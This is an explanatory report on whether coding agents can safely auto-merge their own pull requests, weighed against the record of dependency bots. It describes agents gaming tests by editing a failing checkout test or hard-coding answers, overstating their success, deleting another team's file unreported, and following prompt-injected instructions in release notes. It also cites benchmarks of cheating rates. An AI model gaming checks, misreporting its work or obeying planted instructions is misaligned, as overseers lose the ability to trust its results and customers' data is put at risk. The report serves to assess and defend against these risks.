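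Dormant code would help an attacker less when the attack uses a stolen account, because the real maintainers never authorized the release and can notice it even if the code does nothing suspicious. A maintainer of a popular package is quite likely to notice an unexpected version within three days. This protection is weaker for packages that nobody actively maintains, and it doesn't exist when the attacker is a maintainer, as with XZ Utils.

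## How does a coding agent's change differ from a version bump?

A coding agent can edit almost any file in a repository, including the tests that decide whether its change merges, and usually no other project has run that change first. An update bot normally edits only version references, and other projects usually run the same release. The bots' record is therefore weak support for letting agents merge their own work. Current agents do game tests. In a comparison published in December 2026, agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. Agents also have advantages over bots, such as the ability to repair code that an upgrade breaks.

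### The argument from precedent

The case for extending auto-merge from bots to agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For years, teams have merged bots' updates with no person reading them.
2. The harm was tolerable.
3. Agents' changes resemble bots' updates in the ways that kept the harm tolerable.
4. So teams may let agents merge their own changes too.

Teams did merge updates without reading them, but on a smaller scale than people who cite the practice as a precedent suggest. Third-party automation accounted for about 12% of merged Dependabot updates in He and colleagues' data, and most written policies leave major releases to a person.

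The claim about harm is plausible, but nobody has measured it. GOV.UK and the University of Cambridge loosened their rules after using auto-merge for a while, which suggests that they found the results acceptable. However, most accidental breakages leave little trace, and in the axios attack, the attacker's programming error limited the damage on CI machines.

Even if the harm from auto-merged updates was tolerable, whether agents' changes can also go unreviewed depends on how closely agents resemble update bots. Where they differ, the bots' record is weak evidence about agents, so a team would need evidence from agents themselves. A difference alone wouldn't prove that agents are unsafe.

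### One upgrade, done by a bot and by an agent

In this invented example, version 3.0.0 of `parse-dates` makes two breaking changes. Callers must now state whether the day or the month comes first. The package also now returns `null` instead of raising an error when it can't read a date. The web shop calls the package in four places, including its checkout.

Dependabot changes the version number in the manifest and the lockfile. The shop's tests then fail because none of the four calls specifies the order. A typical merge rule would have left this update to a person anyway, because it is a major release. The pull request stays open until a developer changes the shop's code.

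A coding agent with the same task might work like this:

1. It reads the release notes and compares the package's old and new code.
2. It finds the four calls and adds the day-first setting to each.
3. It runs the tests. One still fails, because it enters `31/02/2026` at the checkout and expects an error, but the package now returns `null`.
4. It adds a line to the checkout code that raises an error when the package returns `null`, and the test passes.
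5. It adds a test that `03/04/2026` means 3 April.
6. It writes a script that converts the delivery dates in the shop's database, which customers typed in various ways, to a standard form.
7. It opens a pull request with a summary of these changes.

That is a good piece of work, and no update bot could do it. But the agent could also have got past step 3 by editing the failing test:

```
existing test:  expect(() => deliveryDay("31/02/2026")).toThrow()
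edited test:    expect(deliveryDay("31/02/2026")).toBe(null)
```

With the edited test, CI passes without the fix in step 4, and the shop accepts orders with no delivery day. An auto-merge rule that requires only passing checks would merge either version.

### What each one can change

A two-line version bump from Dependabot can bring in thousands of changed lines from the package, so an agent's fifty-line patch may well alter less code. Anyone who opens the agent's pull request can also read all fifty lines.

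The bigger difference is where an honest mistake can do damage. A bug in `parse-dates` affects the shop mainly through the functions the shop calls. An agent's mistake could be in the payment code, the rules for who can view customer records, or the script that deploys the site. This contrast doesn't hold for malicious packages, because an installed package can often do anything the shop's own code can.

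Merge rules for bots also rely on information that agents' changes lack. A rule can require a patch release of one named package, but an agent's pull request has no version number, and its title is only the agent's description of the work. A single label may also fail to cover everything in the change. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, classified merged pull requests from the first two months of Anthropic's Claude Code and found that 39.9% of the agent's pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of those that people wrote without it. A rule that accepts "bug fixes" would therefore often let in other kinds of changes too.

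Some agents' changes affect the infrastructure used to test and deploy a program. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, examined about 24,400 merged pull requests that agents opened in June and July 2025. About 4.5% changed both the application and its deployment infrastructure, such as CI workflows or container settings, and more than 70% of those changed CI files. Another 4% to 5% changed only infrastructure. People did not differ much, changing both in 3.3% of their pull requests.

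Dependency bots also edit CI files when they update a GitHub Action, but they change only the reference to the action, while a coding agent can rewrite the whole workflow.

Agents rarely bring in new outside code. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found that only 345 of 26,760 agent pull requests (1.3%) added a dependency. The agents stated a version for 75% of the packages they added, but for only 47% in C# projects. Some of these versions may be ranges such as `>=1.0`, which leave the exact version open.

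A team can make agents more like dependency bots by auto-merging only their changes to certain folders, such as documentation. But the `parse-dates` upgrade changes the checkout, the tests and the database, so a person would still have to review it under such a narrow rule.

### Who else runs the code

A cooldown on `parse-dates` 3.0.0 is useful because other people run or scan the release while the shop waits. Nobody else runs an agent's patch to the shop's checkout, so leaving it unmerged for three days reveals almost nothing unless someone on the team reads it in that time.

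In-house packages are the closest precedent for an agent's change, because they also run in few places and get little outside scrutiny. But GOV.UK trusts updates to its own packages because a second developer has already reviewed each change. If an agent writes and merges a change by itself, no person has reviewed it at any stage.

A team can create some exposure by releasing a change in stages. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and the agent's patch breaks one order in 2,000. If the team first sends 1% of orders, or 100 a day, through the new code, it should expect about one failure every twenty days, compared with five a day at full release. The team would notice a bug that crashed every order within minutes, but could easily miss this one for weeks. It would also miss a wrong delivery day that raised no error, unless a customer complained.

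An agent's patch goes into a single project, which limits the damage if an attacker corrupts it. The malicious axios release, by comparison, reached at least 895 public repositories. But many projects use the same few AI models, so a mistake that one model tends to make could turn up in many programs at once. Maintainers couldn't find the faulty code by searching for a shared version number, and no publisher could withdraw it.

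### Who controls the tests

A dependency bot can affect the tests only indirectly. An update to Jest changes the program that runs them, and in the Trivy attack a bot's update replaced a CI step with malicious code. Unlike a bot, a coding agent can respond to a failed test by rewriting it. Sometimes it should, because a breaking change can make an old test wrong, so a ban on editing tests would block some correct upgrades along with the bad ones.

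Control over CI files matters even more. Soualhi and Suleiman point out that if a pull request changes the workflow that is supposed to check it, a passing result gives no independent assurance. GitHub lets a skipped check satisfy a requirement, so adding one condition that skips the tests could be enough to meet it.

*Reward hacking* is AI researchers' term for getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Editing the checkout test would be an example. So would *hard-coding* an answer, for instance by adding a line that returns 3 April whenever the input is exactly `03/04/2026`. The test would pass, but the code would still misread every other ambiguous date.

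The security startup Gray Swan launched the most current comparison of models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines results taken directly from the tracker with tracker results reported by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

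| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In 1,000 tasks like these, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. The choice of model could therefore matter more than most details of a merge rule. The gaps between models with similar rates are less certain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

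These percentages are not estimates of how many merged changes would contain a cheat. Gray Swan counts several kinds of misconduct, including tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect, and an ordinary coding task may offer fewer opportunities. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

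Another study comes closer to the conditions of auto-merge, where a repository accepts changes that pass its tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy.

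Cheating also spread. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to look at, 70% of agents cheated if they had previously seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they hadn't. Vaid's agents shared a record of submissions, which isn't the same as a repository's history. But agents read existing code before they add to it, so one merged cheat could plausibly become a model for later ones. Version bumps don't spread this way, because Dependabot doesn't copy its previous pull requests.

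Other tests produce lower rates. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), 13 models took shortcuts, such as skipping verification steps and tampering with the functions that evaluate the work, in between 0% and 13.9% of cases. Rogero (2026) reviews this research in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from advanced AI. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but says their methods are becoming more sophisticated.

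Some of this cheating would not carry over to a team's own repository. Rogero describes a study in which Cursor, a coding-tool company, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. NIST, the US standards agency, also found agents solving benchmark tasks with information that the designers hadn't meant them to have. An upgrade like the web shop's usually has no published solution to look up, so the more relevant danger is that the agent edits the tests or hard-codes answers to pass them.

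Rogero also cites evidence from real work. The research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of people's coding sessions with agents and found that the agents often overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. It judged nearly 2% of the transcripts to be severe cases.

A passing test result can mislead even when an agent hasn't cheated. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgement of people who maintain the software. METR, which evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, for comparison.

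The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions were fairly strict or inconsistent. METR adjusted for this and still found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the issue. The human solutions to the same issues averaged about 17 lines, so these weren't huge changes.

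The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do much better. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, and the maintainers had no CI results to consult. METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do.

Poor style is a smaller problem than a broken checkout, but it matters more in an agent's patch than in a version bump. The shop's developers have to maintain any messy code an agent adds to the shop, whereas the publisher of `parse-dates` maintains the code in that package.

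### Outsiders' instructions

Attackers can use both bots and agents to get malicious code into a project. With a bot, the code arrives inside a package, as it did with axios. Agents are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in source code. Suppose the release notes for `parse-dates` 3.0.0 include an instruction for AI agents to send error reports to a new address. A bot may copy the instruction into its pull request, but an agent might follow it and write code that sends customers' details to the attacker.

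The agent in this example faces both dangers, because it installs the package and reads the text that comes with it. The text is also easier for an attacker to supply, because anyone can usually open a bug report in a public repository, while publishing a malicious `parse-dates` requires control of the package. A cooldown on new releases doesn't delay bug reports.

Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules. In a 2025 contest with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts across 22 models, or about 3.4%. In a November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

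With a 0.3% success rate, an attacker who could make 200 independent attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997²⁰⁰). This is only a rough guide to the risk for a coding agent, because contestants often attack a model directly, while someone who plants text in a bug report may never learn how the agent responded.

A team choosing an agent to merge code without human review would need to check both how often the model cheats and how well it resists hidden instructions, since a model can do well on one and worse on the other. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's prompt-injection test but cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

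### Undoing a bad merge

A developer can usually undo a buggy version bump by restoring the old version number and redeploying. The agent's upgrade is harder to undo because of step 6, the script that converts stored delivery dates. Suppose the script reads the day and month in the wrong order and changes `03/04/2026` to 4 March. Reverting the pull request restores the shop's code and the old package version, but the database still contains 4 March. If the script overwrote the original text, the shop needs a backup. The backup won't include orders placed after the merge, so someone has to combine it with the current data by hand.

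Developers and other agents tend to build on a new feature, so removing it a month later may break their work too. A version bump can cause the same problem when a team starts using the new version's features, but a patch or minor update often leaves the team's own code unchanged.

Agents can also do damage while they work, and merge rules don't cover it. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The deletion wasn't part of a pull request, so there would be no commit to revert.

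Users have reported many such incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. Its AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and rated 121 of all the reports as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection doesn't count the tasks agents completed without trouble, so it can't show how often agents misbehave. Only 45 reports concern tampering with tests. Such tampering may be uncommon, but users are also more likely to notice a missing database than a weakened test.

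### What an agent adds

An agent can address some of the weaknesses in the bots' record. It can read the code that changed between two releases of `parse-dates` and trace how the changes affect the shop. It might notice that a patch release has added an unexplained dependency, as axios 1.14.1 did. It can also fix the shop's code the same day, whereas a bot's pull request might wait months for a developer.

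Agents can also improve a project's tests. In Watanabe and colleagues' samples, 18.8% of the agent's pull requests worked on tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. The agent often added tests in the same pull request as it added a feature, fixed a bug or reorganised code. In one project, it raised test coverage from 70% to 94%. Better tests would make the project's dependency updates safer to merge without review.

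This advantage is smaller when the same agent writes both the code and the tests. If it wrongly assumes that the month comes first in a date, it may write a test with the same mistake. That test would pass and raise coverage without making the checkout more reliable.

A second AI model can check for cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming tasks in which agents could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. A bad edit to the checkout test may be less clear, because the package's behaviour really has changed. Catching one cheat also doesn't always prevent another, since 34% of Vaid's agents cheated again after an AI reviewer rejected an earlier cheat.

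An agent can also explain its change and answer questions about it, which may be more useful than release notes. But its answers aren't always honest. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests took shortcuts that the rules prohibited. When AISI asked them afterwards, they acknowledged that this was wrong less than half the time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and that its automated monitor may have missed some cases. These were security exercises, so the rate may differ for software upgrades. Still, a developer reviewing the `parse-dates` upgrade should check whether the existing checkout test changed rather than rely on the agent's summary.

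## What has happened when agents' changes were merged with little or no review?

In public projects, developers have generally undone agents' merged changes no more often than people's, but agents' changes have needed more follow-up fixes. In one comparison, 3.7% of agents' changes needed a fix within a month, compared with 2.3% of people's. Several companies that let software approve low-risk changes report few or no failures. But agents tend to get easier tasks than people, and the changes that teams merge unread are mostly the safest ones, so these results are weak evidence about harder changes.

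### How often people look

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review by a person or an AI. AI tools alone had reviewed another 23%, so about 84% had no recorded human review. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite this study but give 61.4% as the share with no recorded human review.

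Someone may have read a change even if no review was recorded. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, even if a developer had read every line and approved it without commenting. The person who gave the agent the task may also have read the code before the pull request opened. On the other hand, a recorded comment can be as brief as "lgtm" (looks good to me), and 28% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool.

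The choice of repositories also affects the figure. In repositories with pull requests by both agents and people, 69.9% of the agents' pull requests and 69.2% of the people's had no recorded human review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has newer data, up to June 2026, on how many pull requests received a formal review from someone other than the author. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use did. The rate for pull requests with AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few prolific accounts probably cause it. For the accounts that submit the most pull requests, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

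Private companies may be changing faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one anonymous software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests. The share with any human review had fallen from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review had risen from about 19% to 84%.

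Throughout that period, people approved about half of the company's pull requests without a comment. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Human review therefore looks much rarer when measured by comments than by approvals, though an approval without a comment is poor evidence that anyone read the code.

### Reverts, later edits and security flaws

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from public repositories with more than 100 stars, including 4,027 by people. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan followed the merged changes for 90 days and looked for reverts:

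| Author | Merged changes followed | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed significantly from people's. For each change, Kraishan took the file it had altered most and searched later commits to that file for messages that suggested a revert. Some of those commits may have undone a different change to the same file, so the true rates could be considerably lower.

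The human changes came from 810 repositories that agents had also contributed to. Agents opened only 9,750 pull requests in those repositories, but the table includes 17,756 Codex changes. Many of the Codex changes must therefore have come from other projects, and differences between projects could explain part of Codex's low rate.

Kraishan also measured later edits, as commits to that file per 100 lines in the original change. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but the size of the changes alone could account for nearly all of the difference. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Three later commits would give a 495-line change a score of 0.6 and a 52-line change a score of 5.8.

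Kraishan searched the new lines in 8,933 pull requests for patterns that pose security risks, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, perhaps because its changes were so large. A match isn't a confirmed flaw, and the search misses flaws that depend on context, such as a page that doesn't check who is viewing it.

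### Follow-up fixes

Developers often repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for these repairs in repositories with at least 500 stars. For each merged change, they searched the next 30 days for a merged pull request that was classed as a fix and edited one of the same files. A match counted only if it fixed that specific change. Two people judged a sample of the matches, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the rest. One of the researchers rechecked a sample of the fixes that the model had identified and found that 90% were correct.

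Of 4,505 merged changes by agents, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% had a verified one. In the shorter period with data for both agents and people, 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The comparison mostly concerns Codex and Devin, because the shorter period included only four of Cursor's changes and no verified fixes for Copilot's.

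Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of verified fixes in this one, at 5.5%. Both results could be accurate if Codex's users tend to repair its mistakes instead of undoing them. A team that counts only reverts would miss the mistakes that were repaired. The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes, and people opened 27.4%.

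The study provides little evidence on whether more review would have reduced the need for later fixes. Within a repository, the time a change spent under review had no significant association with later fixes, and changes with more review comments were more likely to need a fix, probably because hard changes attract more comments and also go wrong more often. A change that took ten times as many commits as another in the same repository had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

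### Easier tasks and older models

Agents' results look better partly because of the kind of work developers give them. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh examined 9,428 pull requests by agents in popular Python projects, up to November 2025. They found that developers mostly used agents for repetitive, well-defined tasks such as documentation, dependency management and testing, and that projects merged well-defined changes more readily than ones that required a broad understanding of the code.

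The researchers then compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with the same number by people. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the people's, or less likely. The researchers balanced the samples by repository and period, but not by task difficulty.

Agents' changes can have a lower failure rate than people's just because the agents' tasks are easier. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of documentation changes and 10% of new features need undoing, whoever writes them. If agents write 80 documentation changes and 20 features, on average 2.8 of the 100 will need undoing. If people write 20 documentation changes and 80 features, 8.2 will. The agents' failure rate is about a third of the people's, although both groups are equally good at each task.

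Comparisons between reviewed and unreviewed changes have the same problem. A developer is more likely to merge a spelling correction without review than a new payment system, so unreviewed changes would probably fail less often even if review prevented many faults.

Differences between projects can reverse a result. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure settings, such as who can access a server. Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests by "silent" agents, whose involvement isn't disclosed, and 78.9% of those by people. But within the same repositories, silent agents' pull requests were merged 4.0 percentage points less often than people's.

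Silent agents also make human baselines less reliable, because agents made some of the changes credited to people. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from their human sample after finding that bots or AI agents had created them.

Most of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. Kraishan and Takerngsaksiri et al. used data ending in July 2025, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The studies identify the product, such as Codex or Cursor, but not the model it was running. Current models may produce fewer faults, but teams may also give them harder tasks.

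He, Agarwal and colleagues have newer data from the company they followed, extending past the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Although human review declined, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The researchers interpret this and similar results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they didn't trace which change each revert undid, and a rapid increase in new work can lower the share of reverts even if faults become more common. The company is anonymous, so it could be one of those that have published their own accounts.

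### When agents choose dependencies

An agent can let in malicious code before there is anything to merge. The LiteLLM infection that GitGuardian helped investigate began when a coding agent updated the lockfile of a machine-learning experiment. The update downloaded and ran the malware from the compromised release. The experiment was outside the systems that the company's security team monitored. GitGuardian doesn't name the agent or say whether a person had asked for the update.

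Reviewing the change before merging it would not have stopped the malware, because the malware ran during the update. A cooldown in uv, the project's package manager, could have blocked the release unless the agent overrode the setting.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.46% of the versions agents chose when they added or updated a package had a publicly known vulnerability, compared with 1.64% of the versions people chose. A fixed version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Overall, agents fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while people fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. No study seems to have compared the versions that agents choose with the versions that Dependabot proposes.

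The human figures may include some pull requests by bots. Singla and colleagues used 6,618 human pull requests, the same number as Duma and colleagues had before they removed 1,044 pull requests by bots and agents. If some of those came from Dependabot, people would appear to have fixed more vulnerabilities than they did. The human pull requests also averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, while the agents' pull requests averaged fewer than two, so the two groups were probably doing different kinds of work.

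The nearest thing to a comparison with Dependabot comes from Pasiunaite and colleagues. Alongside the agents in their benchmark of security upgrades, they tested a plain package-manager update that moved to the version Snyk recommended and changed nothing else:

| Method | Targeted vulnerabilities fixed | Upgrades that left the project working |
|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 62.2% | 64.2% |
| Claude Code alone | 63.5% | 93.8% |
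| Claude Code with Snyk's scan | 83.7% | 92.8% |
| Snyk's own agent | 97.1% | 92.8% |

Claude Code often left the vulnerable version in place, so its figures in the last column look better than they should. The scan helped it considerably, but Snyk sells security scanning and has an interest in that result. A thorough required check would have blocked many of the plain updates that broke a project, so the agents' main advantage would be finishing upgrades that a bot would have left for a person.

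Agents can also choose outdated versions. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that checks each version an agent writes into a manifest, blocks it if it isn't the latest, and gives the agent the latest version number. This should reduce the number of old vulnerabilities, but it conflicts with a cooldown, because the latest version can be malicious, as it was during the axios attack.

### Companies that let software approve changes

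Some companies now let software approve changes that would previously have needed a human reviewer. The table covers three of the more detailed accounts, and each company is the only source for its figures.

| Company | What can merge without human review | Volume | Safeguards | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Low-risk changes by approved automated tools and some by employees | 331,720 changes | Risk score, AI review, daily limits, and a delay in which people can reject a tool's change | Reverts at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents at a fiftieth |
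| Vercel | Styling, documentation, tests, code reorganisation, and features that are switched off | 671 changes in a trial; now 58% of pull requests in one repository | AI risk labels, and human review for security, payments, infrastructure and changes to 100 or more files | No reverts in the trial |
| Intercom | Changes that its AI reviewer considers small and simple enough | Over 19% of pull requests in its two main codebases | Several specialised AI reviewers, and an engineer who watches the release | No reverts in a pilot of over 100 changes |

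Meta's system, RADAR, is by far the largest. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that some of its changes come from an AI agent that follows standard instructions for tasks such as removing unused code. These changes can merge without human review only if earlier changes made from the same instructions caused no production incidents and few reverts over the previous 60 days. An AI reviewer also reads each new change and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe.

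Meta excludes instructions with "test" in their name, so that agents don't alter the testing system without oversight. Code that falls under US financial-reporting rules also needs a human reviewer.

RADAR's failure rates are low partly because it selects safe changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's risk score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then contain the remaining 40%, so their incident rate would be about one-thirteenth of the flagged group's, even if people reviewed both groups in the same way.

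The failure rates also cover all 535,290 changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. Adams and colleagues don't publish the number of reverts or incidents. They mention that experts examined the incidents, and the experts apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. At least one other figure in the paper can't be right as written, because it reports a reduction of over 330% in the median time to close a change.

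*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, a post by Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), gives counts from Vercel, a web-hosting company. Vercel had Google's Gemini model label each pull request as high or low risk. The labels had no effect at first, and engineers could report mistakes in them before Vercel began using them to approve changes. The company planned to end the trial if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times its usual rate.

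Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. If the unreviewed changes had been reverted at the same rate as the reviewed ones, there would have been two or three reverts, so the difference could be due to chance. Engineers also chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and they may have requested review for the ones that worried them. Vercel's figures don't separate changes written by agents from those written by people.

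The labels are imperfect. Gemini marked 92% of security-related pull requests as high risk, so the other 8% could skip review unless another rule required it. Vercel also counts changes to tests as low risk, although an agent can get bad code merged by weakening a test. Human review didn't catch every problem either. The trial's only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that Gemini had marked as high risk and a person had approved.

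Intercom, which makes customer-service software, comes closest to letting agents merge their own work. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, in four weeks Claude wrote 497 changes that an AI system then reviewed, approved and shipped. Changes at Intercom usually reach production 12 minutes after they merge. The company doesn't report how many of the 497 it reverted.

Intercom compares all its AI-written code with code written by people. In its server-side code, it reverted 0.53% of the AI-written changes and 5.39% of the others. However, over 93% of its pull requests are "agent-driven", which a reply on the Fin blog defines as an engineer describing the problem and Claude Code writing all the code. The remaining changes are a small and probably unusual group, perhaps including work that was too difficult for the agent.

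Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the company doubled its deployments. This is encouraging, but Intercom was also changing much else about how it builds software. Vercel and Intercom both sell AI products, so they benefit from showing that this kind of automation is safe.

Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports that the marketing-software company Customer.io had no production incidents after AI approved 500 pull requests. The time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. This is also the company's own account, and 500 changes are too few to rule out a serious problem. If each change had an independent 0.6% chance of causing an incident, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 500 (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With that 0.6% risk, a company that merged 400 such changes a week would average two or three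 incidents a week.
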